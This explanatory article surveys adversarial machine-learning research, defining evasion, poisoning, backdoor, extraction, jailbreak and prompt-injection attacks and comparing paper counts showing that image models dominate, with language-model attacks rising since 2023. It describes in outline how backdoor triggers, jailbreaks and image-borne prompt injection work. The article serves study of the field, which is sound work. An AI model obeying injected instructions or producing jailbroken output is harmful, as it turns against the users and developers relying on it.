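# Which machine-learning models adversarial attack research targets most, and why computer vision dominates it

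## What is an adversarial attack, and which kinds of model can be attacked?

An adversarial attack is any deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model fail, or leak information, by manipulating its inputs, its training data or the queries it answers. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Companies use such models to label photographs, transcribe speech, block spam and flag suspicious payments, and in several of these jobs someone can gain from the model's mistakes. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report more than 11,354 references in the field on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

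The standard example of an adversarial attack uses a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested GoogLeNet, an image classifier (a model that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list). They raised or lowered the photograph's pixel values by 0.007 on the model's own scale, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, so the altered picture looks the same to a person. GoogLeNet's label nevertheless changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

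Lowd and Meek had tested a similar idea on email in 2005. The spam filters they studied classified a message by the statistics of its words, so a spammer could change the classification by adding words typical of legitimate mail, without altering the advertisement. They tried this "good word attack" on two types of filter, and an attacker who got no feedback from the filter could get half of the currently blocked spam past either one. The change doesn't have to be invisible, since the advertisement only has to reach a person who can read it.

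### The formal definition

The altered photograph and the padded email are both adversarial examples: inputs that someone altered on purpose so that a trained model gets them wrong. The usual formal definition comes from work on images, as Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, point out. Let f be a classifier and x an input that it labels correctly as y. An adversarial example is a second input x′ that meets two conditions:

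‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

The input x′ lies within distance ε (epsilon) of x, and the model gets it wrong. The difference x′ − x is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change, and the subscript p indicates which norm.

The measured size of a change to an image depends on the norm. Suppose an attack changes every pixel in a 100-by-100 grey image by 0.01, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The L-infinity norm, the largest change to any one pixel, is 0.01, and the L0 norm, the number of pixels changed, is 10,000. If the attack instead turns a single black pixel white, both norms are 1. The L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, is 1 in both cases. A budget of 0.01 is therefore meaningful only if the norm is stated.

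The formula is well suited to pixels but rather badly suited to spam, because a paragraph of added words can be a large change by any of these norms and the message still works as spam. In a loan application, a small change can alter the correct decision. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing an applicant's employment status from "employed" to "unemployed", which alters one value, the smallest possible L0 change, but describes a different applicant whom the lender would be right to turn down. Work outside vision often needs a looser definition with no distance in it, such as the one in the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues, which requires only a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave.

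### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

An evasion attack targets a trained model through the inputs it receives in use. The panda and good-words examples are both evasion attacks, because the attacker did not influence the training and controlled only the inputs the model received afterwards.

A poisoning attack corrupts the data that a model learns from. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on a spam filter, in which Nelson and colleagues planted long runs of words from legitimate mail in messages that the filter then learned as spam. The filter began to block genuine mail, and people soon stop using a filter that does that. Other poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally except when a particular trigger appears. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images. The resulting classifier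 gave the attacker's chosen label to any picture with the patch.

Some attacks take information from a model without changing its answers. Membership inference reveals whether a given person's record was in the training data, which is by itself a breach of privacy if the data came from patients with a rare disease. Data reconstruction recovers the records themselves. Model extraction builds an exact or approximate copy of the model by sending it many queries and studying the answers. Attackers often use extraction to prepare an evasion attack, because they can use a good copy to work out how to defeat the original.

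Two more terms describe attacks on language models, which produce text in reply to text. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Vassilev and colleagues attribute much of this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. Neither attack fits the formula above, because a jailbreak has no single correct label and no obvious ε. Counts of "adversarial attacks" can therefore differ considerably depending on whether they include jailbreaks.

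### What the attacker knows, and how researchers keep score

A threat model is the set of stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model or work with a substitute. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. Few real attackers have white-box access, and researchers assume it mainly to test a model against the worst case. Black-box attacks can still be practical, as Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

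White-box access matters mainly because it lets the attacker compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that, for an image, the gradient shows whether to make each pixel brighter or darker.

Adversarial training is the best-known defence, in which the developer builds adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a network that reads handwritten digits. They let the attack change each pixel by as much as a quarter of the range from black to white, which still leaves the digits easy for people to read. Adversarial training cut the network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured this improvement with the same simple attack they had used in training. A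 fairer test is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence it faces. Tramèr and colleagues later built such attacks against 13 published defences and got past all of them.

The digit networks also illustrate transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example built against one model to fool another. Examples that Goodfellow and colleagues built against the undefended network caused 19.6% errors on the defended one, and examples built against the defended network caused 40.9% errors on the undefended one. An attacker with no access to the target model's internals can therefore build examples against a substitute. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) perturbed the word-frequency scores of some spam messages and picked out the words whose scores had risen and which otherwise occurred only in legitimate mail.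 In a method recognisably the same as the good word attack of twenty years earlier, it then added these "magic words" to new spam and tested the messages on filters built on language models, without using the filters' parameters.

Researchers usually report the outcome as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 pictures right, and an attack makes it misclassify 45 of those 90. Robust accuracy is 45% over all 100 pictures, or 50% if the tester attacked only the 90 that the model first got right. Robust accuracy figures are comparable only if they use the same denominator, attack and budget.

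### Kinds of model, by what they take in

Vassilev and colleagues list images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tabular data (records with named columns, such as loan applications or patient files) as the most common kinds of input in the literature. Other models work on graphs, which are sets of items and the links between them, such as the accounts in a social network. Still others are agents that learn by reinforcement learning, acting in an environment and collecting rewards. NIST's taxonomy also covers reinforcement learning. The table gives one possible goal for an attacker in each case.

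| What the model takes in | A typical job | One goal for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Images and video | Recognising road signs | Make a stop sign register as a speed-limit sign |
| Text | Answering questions in a chatbot | Obtain instructions that the chatbot's developers trained it to refuse |
| Speech | Turning a recording into text | Make an ordinary-sounding recording come out as words of the attacker's choice |
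| Tabular records | Spotting card fraud | Pass off a fraudulent payment as legitimate by changing 100 euros to 101 |
| Program files and network traffic | Detecting malicious software | Get a malicious program past the detector while it still runs |
| Graphs | Finding fake accounts | Make a fake account look genuine by linking it to real ones |
| The surroundings of a reinforcement-learning agent | Steering a robot | Provoke a harmful move by altering what the sensors report |

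The "Images" row covers laser scans, radar and infrared pictures as well as photographs. Program files involve a complication that photographs mostly lack. A malware detector works on a list of numbers computed from the program, not on the program itself. Researchers call the set of such lists the feature space, and the set of real objects (programs, payments, web pages) the problem space. An attacker may find a list that defeats the detector and then discover that no working program produces it.

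Surveys that count attacks by "model type" normally group them by these kinds of input or by application, not by architecture, the internal design of the model. Models that take the same kind of input can differ in architecture, and vice versa. Severi and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, poisoned malware classifiers with four different architectures (neural networks, gradient boosting, random forests and support vector machines). A count by architecture would include that paper four times, rather than once as in a count by input. Architecture would also be an awkward dividing line because adversarial examples often transfer from one architecture to another.

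Sorting models by input is imperfect. A spam filter works on text, yet Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on spam filters under cybersecurity. A model that accepts both pictures and text belongs in two rows of the table. Some counts use "analytics" for models that work on records, program files, graphs, signals or network traffic, which combines at least three rows. Two surveys of the same papers could therefore report quite different counts just by sorting them differently.

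### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The models that researchers attack most in their papers may not be the most vulnerable models, or the ones criminals attack most. People often confuse these categories, usually by taking the many papers about image classifiers as proof that image classifiers are unusually fragile or unusually at risk.

Publication counts measure only how much effort researchers have put into attacking each kind of model. Image models have received by far the most, possibly because images are convenient to work with.

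Comparing the vulnerability of different kinds of model requires attacking them equally hard, and it is not clear what "equally hard" would mean. No common scale covers both a change of 0.007 to every pixel in a photograph and three added words in an email. Robust accuracy is a percentage for both images and text, but the difference between the two scores does not show which model is safer.

Evidence of criminal attacks on models has to come from incidents, and it is patchy because attackers do not publish their methods and victims may never notice that a model was the weak point. Criminals' choice of target also depends on what makes money. Spammers were already adding words common in legitimate email to get past filters when Lowd and Meek measured how well this worked. In contrast, researchers at Google altered an image of a panda so that a model labelled it a gibbon, and it is hard to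 see how anyone would profit from that error.

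## Which kinds of model does published research attack most?

Published research attacks image models most, by a wide margin. Two groups have classified the papers by kind of model. A security company found that computer vision (models that work with images and video) made up 65% of the research up to 2019. A university group put it at 56% of papers in selected venues since 2010. A literature review for the UK government reached the same conclusion but gave no percentage. The ranking seems reliable, but the percentages are less certain because they depend on which papers each group counted and how it classified them.

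### Adversa's count of papers from 2010 to 2019

The most detailed breakdown is in *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*, which Alex Polyakov and Eugene Neelou of the Israeli company Adversa published in April 2021. They collected 1,932 papers posted between 2010 and 2019 on arXiv, a public server that hosts papers without peer review, and divided the attacked systems into four areas.

| Area | What it covers | Share |
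|---|---|---|
| Vision | Computer vision | 65% |
| Analytics | Data analysis across several industries | 18% |
| Language | Text and speech recognition | 13% |
| Autonomy | Reinforcement learning | 4% |

The collection includes only papers that involve a malicious attacker. The company left out papers that use adversarial examples to explain a model's decisions, or adversarial training to make a model more reliable in general. Papers on attacks make up 49.0% of the collection and papers on defences 47.2%, with surveys and software tools making up the rest. A paper about protecting an image classifier may therefore count towards vision as much as a paper about attacking one.

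Adversa does not make clear what the 65% is a share of. The obvious reading is the 1,932 papers, but it could be a share of attack cases, since the notes on method describe grouping "attacked AI applications" and the chapter on applications mentions over 1,000 attack cases. The ranking would probably be the same either way.

A second table divides the same research by type of data. The first two columns below come from the company, and the third is inferred by arithmetic.

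| Type of data | Share | Area it probably belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 60.8% | Vision |
| Text | 10.0% | Language |
| Record | 5.5% | Analytics |
| Binary (program files) | 4.3% | Analytics |
| Audio | 4.1% | Language |
| Graph | 3.2% | Analytics |
| Signal | 3.0% | Analytics |
| Agent | 2.8% | Autonomy |
| 3D | 2.2% | Vision |
| Traffic | 2.1% | Analytics |
| Video | 1.9% | Vision |

Records, program files, graphs, signals and network traffic add up to 18.1%, almost exactly the share for analytics. Images, 3D data and video add up to 64.9%, almost exactly the share for vision. The other two areas match less closely (text and audio add up to 14.1%, against 13% for language, and agents make up 2.8%, against 4% for autonomy), so the figures are good evidence, but not proof, that the areas correspond to these data types. If they do, analytics is a mixed category. A loan application,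 a computer virus and a social network have little in common except that they aren't images, text or audio. Analytics would then rank second only because it combines five data types, each below 6%, while text alone makes up 10.0%.

The breakdown by application is narrower still. The table below groups the applications by the area each probably belongs to.

| Area | Application | Share |
|---|---|---|
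| Vision | Image classification | 43.4% |
| Vision | Face recognition | 6.7% |
| Vision | Object detection | 2.7% |
| Vision | Semantic segmentation | 2.0% |
| Vision | Medical imaging | 1.9% |
| Analytics | Data analytics | 6.4% |
| Analytics | Malware detection | 4.3% |
| Language | Speech recognition | 3.0% |
| Language | Sentiment analysis | 2.9% |
| Autonomy | Reinforcement learning | 2.7% |
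| Various | The remaining 48 applications | 24.1% |

Image classification, which gives a whole picture a single label, makes up two-thirds of the vision share and is more than three times the size of the entire language share. Object detection, which finds and names the things in a picture, accounts for 2.7%, and semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel, accounts for 2.0%.

Most of this research also concerns evasion, which accounts for 81.0% of the attacks that Adversa counted. Poisoning follows at 6.8%, then membership inference at 3.5%, backdoors at 2.3% and model extraction at 1.9%. The panda misclassified as a gibbon is therefore close to a typical case. Adversa's figures are not accurate to a tenth of a percentage point. It gives 9.5% for a broader group that contains poisoning, backdoors and trojans (models that someone has tampered with before distributing them), but its separate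 figures for those three add up to 10.3%.

The collection spans a decade, with yearly totals of 4, 3, 2, 5, 5, 20, 56, 218, 617 and 1,002. Of the 1,932 papers, 1,619, or 84%, date from 2018 and 2019, and only 95 date from the first seven years, so the percentages mainly describe two years of research. They are also old, since the company counted over 1,500 more papers for 2020 but did not break them down. The 13% for language dates from almost three years before the release of ChatGPT.

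### How "most studied" became "most vulnerable"

Adversa, which sells advice on AI security, announced its findings in a press release, *Exclusive Secure and Trusted AI Report in Response to EU AI Regulations* (2021). The report calls the AI industry "terrifyingly unprepared" for attacks, forecasts a market for AI security worth $2 billion to $6 billion by 2025, and ends with the company's contact details. Adversa gains from making the threat look large, but it's hard to see what it would gain from exaggerating vision's share of the research at the expense of language's. Its commercial interest is therefore a better reason to distrust the report's tone than its percentages.

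Some press coverage misinterpreted the percentages. Biometric Update's *Research into making AI safe soars* opened by saying that, according to the firm, computer vision is the most vulnerable part of AI. It then described the 65% as a share of "exploits", and the most studied industries as the ones most attractive to criminals. None of this follows from a count of research papers, nearly half of which propose defences. Adversa had warned against this mistake, writing that the dominance of image attacks "shouldn't mislead you into thinking that other AI applications are less vulnerable".

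The company also suggested that the less-studied applications might be at greater risk because fewer people are working on defences for them. This is plausible, but the report gives no evidence for it, and counting papers couldn't provide any. The lack of published defences would matter less if those published for images didn't work, and Polyakov and Neelou themselves write that the field has dozens of effective attacks and "almost no efficient defenses".

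The confusion is partly the company's fault. It uses chapter titles such as "AI Areas Under Attacks", calls computer vision "the most popular AI victim", and describes vision as "the most targeted AI area" in its Adversa web announcement. A hurried reader could easily think these phrases describe actual crime. Neelou was clearer when he told a journalist for Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems* that the material came mostly from academia. The article also reports his view that real attacks were not yet numerous.

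Dark Reading correctly described the 65% as a share of papers, and PortSwigger likewise wrote in *Security industry needs to tackle nascent AI threats before it’s too late* that vision accounts for most of the *work* on attacks. But Dark Reading gave 2019 as the year with over 1,500 papers, when it was 2020. Biometric Update reported 3,500 papers in the last two years of the period, but the yearly figures for 2019 and 2020 add up to about 2,500. The 3,500 figure is close to the total for all eleven years, which is 1,932 plus about 1,500.

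### The FRAME dataset

The second count comes from *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), which presents a tool for estimating which attacks the owner of a machine-learning system should worry about. The owner fills in a questionnaire, and the tool scores each type of attack by how feasible it is, how often similar attacks have succeeded and how much damage it would do. To get the success rates, the three researchers, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, built a dataset of published attacks, and the count by domain is a by-product of it.

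The researchers ran many Google Scholar searches, most of which paired a type of attack with one of seven domains: cybersecurity, language, computer vision, networks, speech, healthcare and finance. They kept papers published since 2010 in a fixed list of conferences and journals. They then used ChatGPT-4o, a language model, to record the model attacked, the data, the type of attack and its success rate for each paper. A paper that tested a white-box and a black-box attack in two domains produced four records.

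Shapira and colleagues report that computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in their dataset, and cybersecurity for 21%. The number of vision papers began to rise steeply in 2017 and peaked in 2021. During that period, vision papers outnumbered cybersecurity papers by three to one and language papers by ten to one. Shapira and colleagues don't give the total number of papers, so the language share could be dozens of papers or hundreds.

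They checked the language model's work by hand on 50 randomly chosen records and gave it an average accuracy score of 0.8. With a sample this small, if each record were simply right or wrong, the accuracy over the whole dataset could plausibly be anything from about 0.67 to 0.89. An error rate of one in five probably has little effect on the count of papers by domain, because a paper's domain is among the easiest facts to extract. Random mistakes would also tend to even out the domains, since a large group loses more papers to mislabelling than it gains. Errors could have produced vision's lead only if the model consistently labelled other papers as vision.

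The list of venues is a bigger worry. It includes five conferences devoted to computer vision and eleven on security and privacy, but only one devoted to language (EMNLP) and one to speech (Interspeech). It omits ACL, the main annual conference for research on language. The ten-to-one ratio between vision and language therefore partly reflects where the researchers looked. The searches also omit "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", so a paper on attacking chatbots could enter the dataset only if a more general search happened to find it. FRAME is therefore a poor guide to recent work on language models, even though it came out in 2025.

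The same argument doesn't weaken vision's wide lead over cybersecurity, because security had more than twice as many dedicated conferences on the list as vision and about as many searches.

The attacks also differ by domain. About 55% of the recorded attacks on vision and speech models are white-box, while about 55% of those in language and cybersecurity, and up to 60% of those on networks, are black-box. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this is because researchers can easily get vision and speech models and their data, while security companies' models are usually secret. Across all domains, more than 80% of the records describe attacks that make a model give wrong answers rather than slow it down or extract private information, and in language the figure is 94%. Physical attacks, in which someone changes an object or plays a sound in the real world, make up 14.5% of the speech records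 and none of the language ones.

### Reviews that rank image models first without a percentage

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned a review from Queen's University Belfast, *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*. Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues went through about 18,000 publications from 2013 to 2023 and analysed 415 in full, including 323 academic papers. They conclude that most academic research looks "exclusively" at image recognition. They attribute this to how simple it is to generate attacks on images, which they say doesn't carry over to other applications.

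The word "exclusively" makes this a stronger claim than either of the percentages, because it excludes papers that test their method on both photographs and text. The review gives no figure for it, but does give figures for other features of the papers. About 60% assume white-box access, and 25% assume that the attacker can easily interfere with the model's training. The review calls both assumptions unrealistic.

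Martinez del Rincon and colleagues also chose their papers by venue. They name conferences in vision, machine learning and security, but none in language, and they admit that keeping to the top tier "may overlook a substantial body of research". Choosing by venue is especially likely to miss research that is spread across many venues. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 53 papers on attacks against models for tabular data in 46 different venues, and few fixed lists would include most of those papers.

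*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) has some evidence that vision's lead doesn't come only from counting papers at vision conferences. The survey found more than 400 papers on attacks and defences from the previous three years at six leading venues, some for computer vision and some for machine learning in general. The general venues published such papers almost as often as the vision venues, and most of the papers there used image models as their test case. Leaving out the vision conferences would shrink vision's lead but wouldn't remove it.

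The two sets of papers had different aims, however. About 74% of those in the machine-learning venues dealt with defences, compared with 40% in the vision venues. Many researchers in the first group wanted to make models robust in general and tested their methods on images. Their work is still classed as vision when papers are counted by data type, so vision's share includes some research that isn't specifically about images. None of these sources measures how much.

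*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey of attacks on security software, also says that most of the research has focused on computer vision, particularly image recognition. It is one of the few sources to mention architecture, and it says that the research on images has centred on convolutional neural networks, which scan a picture in small patches and were common in vision systems at the time. The survey gives no count, and it isn't fully independent of FRAME, because one of its authors, Asaf Shabtai, later worked on both.

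### How large is the field?

The size of the field depends heavily on who defines it. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, tracks English-language articles on adversarial machine learning. For 2019 to 2024, it lists 8,984 articles with at least one author in China (27% of the world total) and 6,064 with at least one in the United States (18%). These figures imply a world total of roughly 33,000 articles.

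That is about 5,500 articles a year. Adversa found 1,002 papers for 2019 and a little over 1,500 for 2020. The NIST taxonomy's count for 2021 to July 2024 averages about 3,200 a year. The Belfast team started with 18,000 publications from eleven years and judged 323 academic papers worth analysing in full. Growth in research explains some of the gap between these numbers, and different definitions explain much of the rest. Adversa searched one server and counted only papers that involved a malicious attacker. The Emerging Technology Observatory draws on a large collection of scholarly articles from many sources, and according to its documentation, errors in sorting articles into subjects affect its numbers. Its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes an expanded classification of research fields, so the sorting itself has also changed.

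Emerging Technology Observatory's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* counts about 210,000 cybersecurity articles from 2017 to 2022. Machine-learning security is a small part of that total, but it includes many of the most-cited papers.

The collections seem to differ in content as well as size. Adversa attributed 47% of its papers to the United States, more than double the Emerging Technology Observatory's figure. Some of the difference reflects a real change, because between 2019 and 2024 annual output doubled in China, grew almost fivefold in India and fell by 9% in the United States. But Adversa also expected its method to miss a good deal of Chinese research. Some countries use a given preprint server more than others, which skews a sample drawn from it and could also skew the mix of subjects. The Observatory's collection is the largest, but it can't be used to check this because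 it divides articles by country and organisation, not by the kind of model attacked, and so has no figure for vision.

### Comparing the counts

| Count | Where the papers came from | Years | What it includes | How it divides them | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversa | One preprint server | 2010–2019 | Attacks and defences involving a malicious attacker | Area, data type, application, industry | 65% |
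| Shapira and colleagues | Google Scholar, limited to listed venues | 2010 onwards | Papers that report an attack | Domain | 56% |
| Martinez del Rincon and colleagues | Two databases, limited to leading venues | 2013–2023 | Attacks and defences involving a malicious attacker | Type of attack or defence | "Most", with no figure |
| Emerging Technology Observatory | A broad collection of English-language articles | 2019–2024 | Articles classified as adversarial machine learning | Country and organisation | No figure |

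The two percentages for vision are reasonably close, even though one group took unreviewed papers from a single server, the other took papers from selected venues, and only one included defences. Both groups found that vision's share was above half and more than twice that of the next category.

The three samples are not independent, though. Researchers often post a paper on a preprint server and then present it at a leading conference, so the same paper can appear in both collections and in the Belfast review. This overlap makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among three separate samples would be.

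Below first place, the sources' categories don't match. Adversa's 18% for analytics isn't comparable to FRAME's 21% for cybersecurity, because analytics includes patient records and social networks, which have nothing to do with security. Even within Adversa's report, the share for security depends on how the research is sorted. Program files and network traffic, the data types that most obviously belong to security, together make up only 6.4%, but cybersecurity gets 17% when the same research is sorted by industry. Spam filters, which fit under either text or cybersecurity, may account for some of the gap. Vision mostly avoids this problem because nearly every scheme puts photographs in the same category.

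The starting dates also favour vision slightly. Lowd and Meek's work on spam filters came too early for any of these counts. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues start their count in 2013 because, they write, the first academic paper to describe adversarial attacks on machine learning appeared that year, a claim that overlooks the spam research. There was so little of this earlier work that adding it would hardly change the percentages, but it would correct the impression that the field began with images.

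Counting papers is also a crude measure, because none of the counts weights papers by influence or by how closely the target resembles a working system. A new attack that hundreds of later researchers adopt counts the same as a small variation that nobody uses, and an attack on a toy digit reader counts the same as one on a product with millions of users. The counts therefore don't measure how much anyone has learned about each kind of model.

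They also don't compare vision's share of attack papers with its share of all machine-learning research. If two-thirds of all machine-learning research in 2018 and 2019 had been about images, a 65% share of attack papers would be expected and would show no special preference for attacking image models. If images made up a third, attack researchers would be choosing them about twice as often as machine-learning researchers overall.

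## Have attacks on language models overtaken attacks on image models?

Attacks on language models have probably overtaken attacks on image models in the newest research, if jailbreaks and prompt injection count as attacks. If only small, bounded changes to an input count, image models probably still lead. The evidence for both answers is weaker than the evidence for image models' earlier lead, because nobody seems to have published a count covering both kinds of model since 2023.

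The older counts can't show whether attacks on language models have overtaken attacks on image models, because Adversa's count ends in 2019, the Belfast review ends in 2023, and FRAME's searches left out the usual terms for attacks on chatbots.

FRAME's vision papers peaked in 2021, but the peak may reflect how the collection was built rather than a move away from images. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted attack papers from 2010 to 2025 by following the references in review articles, and its totals fall after 2022. It attributes the fall to citation lag, meaning that reviews miss the newest work because they take time to research, write and publish. FRAME's peak may have a similar cause, since Google Scholar tends to list much-cited papers first.

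### Counts of attacks on language models since 2023

The largest count is in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, took 932 papers from a database of language-model security research kept by Promptfoo, which makes testing tools. They used a language model to extract every attack the papers mentioned and excluded attacks on training, which left 863 papers.

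| Period | Papers mentioning an attack on a language model in use |
|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 3 |
| July–December 2023 | 42 |
| January–June 2024 | 74 |
| July–December 2024 | 120 |
| January–June 2025 | 183 |
| July–December 2025 | 182 |
| January to early April 2026 | 259 |

The last period covers little more than three months but has more papers than any earlier full half-year. Of the 863 papers, 712 mention jailbreaking and 192 mention prompt injection, with some mentioning both. But a paper can mention an attack without being about it. GCG, a method for generating jailbreaks automatically, appears in 376 papers, many of which presumably cite it only for comparison. Promptfoo also doesn't publish its rules for including papers, so some of the growth could come from more thorough collecting.

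A narrower search gives much smaller numbers. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2026), a review of jailbreaking, searched six databases and the main conferences for work from 2022 to August 2026. It found 271 candidate studies or methods on attacks and 88 on defences. After removing duplicates and irrelevant work, it listed 116 distinct attacks and 63 defences.

Research on attacks against robots and other machines controlled by large AI models is growing too. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) found one attack in 2022, one in 2023, five in 2024, 21 in 2025 and 30 by mid-August 2026.

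There doesn't appear to be a matching year-by-year count for image models, and comparing totals from different collections can be misleading. Adversa searched a whole preprint server and counted defences as well as attacks, while Promptfoo's database is a selection that focuses on attacks. Adversa found 1,002 papers for 2019, of which about 650 were about images if vision had the same 65% share that year as in the whole collection. Iyer and colleagues have 365 papers on language models for 2025, but the lower figure may partly reflect how the papers were collected. A fair comparison needs one collection that applies the same rule to both kinds of model.

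### Carlini's list and its continuation

The closest thing to such a collection is a list of adversarial-example papers started by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher now at Anthropic. It had more than 1,000 papers by November 2019, according to the last update of his reading list for newcomers (Carlini, 2018). It had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced that a research group at the Japanese university would continue it. The continuation covers papers posted on arXiv since 15 September 2025 and had added 2,806 by 1 September 2026, or about 240 a month.

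The Waseda University group selects papers with a classifier that it trained on Carlini's list. The classifier first gives each word in a paper a weight, which is high if the paper uses the word often and few other papers use it. "Perturbation" can therefore get a much higher weight than "the", which gets almost none. Logistic regression then combines the weights into a score from 0% to 100% for how much the paper resembles those on Carlini's list. The page shows every paper that scores at least 40%.

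The group reports an AUC of 0.998 on papers it kept out of training, which means the classifier scores a random paper from Carlini's list above a random paper from outside it 99.8% of the time. That is an excellent result, but it measures agreement with the old list, which treats "adversarial examples" as another name for evasion attacks. A paper about planting false memories in a chatbot-based assistant may share little vocabulary with that literature, so it could score below 40% and be left out of the continuation. The continuation therefore probably undercounts newer kinds of attack.

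It also picks up papers that have little to do with attacks on models. The August 2026 entries include a study of legal reasoning that uses "adversarial self-play" and a mathematical paper on dividing defensive resources in a game.

### One month of papers, sorted by input

The continuation doesn't sort its papers by kind of model, so the table below gives this reference's own count of the 226 papers listed for August 2026, based only on their titles. Each paper appears in one row, under the input its title names or clearly implies. The count includes both attacks and defences.

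| Input | All papers | Score 80–100% | Score 50–79% | Score 40–49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, including language models and agents built on them | 86 | 15 | 39 | 32 |
| Images and video | 32 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Images and language together | 24 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Graphs, network traffic, program files, records and sensor data | 19 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Speech | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unclear, purely theoretical or off topic | 63 | 22 | 23 | 18 |
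| Total | 226 | 77 | 94 | 55 |

Text leads images by 86 to 32, but some of the sorting is debatable:

- Seven of the text papers concern agents that operate a computer or phone. Many such agents read screenshots, so these papers could belong with images and language together, which would leave 79 for text.
- A paper on classifying malware from pictures of its code counts under program files, although the model reads an image.
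- A paper on jailbreaking models that turn a still image into a video counts under images, although these models often take written prompts too.
- A title that names only a training method or a type of network counts as unclear. "Perspective-Invariant Attack" is one example, and that paper is very likely about images.

The 63 unclear papers matter most, because researchers who work on robustness in general often test their methods on images. Images would overtake text only if at least 55 of these papers were about images, which is unlikely because several are pure theory or off topic.

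The scores support the suspicion that the list under-counts attacks on language models. Among the papers that most resemble Carlini's list, those scoring 80% or more, 16 are on images and 15 are on text. Among those that only just made the list, 3 are on images and 32 are on text. If this pattern continues below the 40% cut-off, the list leaves out many more papers on language models than on image models. Raising the cut-off to 80% would reduce text's clear lead to a near tie.

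Searching titles for the best-known terms would miss most of this work. Only 23 of the 226 titles contain "jailbreak" or "prompt injection", and several of those papers involve images. Many of the other text papers concern false documents planted in the sources a language model searches, or malicious add-ons for agents.

One month can't show when the change happened, and August 2026 may not be typical. But the result fits the view of Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who write in *Position* that adversarial research has shifted towards large language models and other generative models. They don't give a count, but few people have followed this literature as closely as Carlini, one of the co-authors.

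### Attacks that reach a language model through an image

Many chatbots now accept pictures as well as text, and an attacker can use the picture to change what the chatbot writes. One method is to put written instructions in the picture, where a filter that checks only typed text won't find them. Another is to alter the pixels slightly, as in the panda example, but to get a forbidden answer instead of a wrong label. This second method uses a standard image-attack technique to jailbreak the chatbot.

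Surveys classify these attacks differently. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) covers them as part of vision research. For models that combine vision and language, it groups altered images, prompt injection and jailbreaks together because they work in similar ways. Iyer and colleagues count such attacks under language models, and their category for adversarial perturbations on images contains 126 separately named attacks. A paper on jailbreaking a chatbot with an altered photograph could therefore count toward vision in one survey and language in another.

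Sorting papers by conference no longer separates vision research from language research, because CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, now publishes a good deal of work on language. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked the subjects of CVPR papers from 2017 to 2025. Until 2022 the main topics were purely visual, such as detecting objects in three dimensions. Work that combines vision with language then grew so quickly that vision-language models ranked second among topics over the whole period, with about 124 papers. About 65 more papers came under "large language models".

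The overlap is especially large in robotics, where vision-language-action models turn camera images and verbal instructions into a robot's movements. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* covers 58 attacks, of which 25 target these models and 14 target language models alone.

It makes sense to count these attacks separately, as the August table does, because adding them to either side hides what they have in common with the other. Language leads that month either way. It would lead by 86 to 56 if all 24 papers on images and language together counted as vision, and by 110 to 32 if they all counted as language. Among the papers scoring 80% or more, however, the leader depends on how the mixed papers are counted. Vision leads by 31 to 15 if they count as vision, and language leads by 30 to 16 if they count as language.

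### How the definition changes the answer

The narrowest definition is the formal one from image research, which allows only small changes within a fixed budget. Rando and colleagues give the typical budget for images as 8/255, meaning each pixel can move up or down by at most 8 steps on a 256-level scale. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the label "dog" would be correct. A jailbreak needs no such limit, because a chatbot shouldn't give the forbidden answer to any prompt. The narrow definition therefore excludes nearly all jailbreaks.

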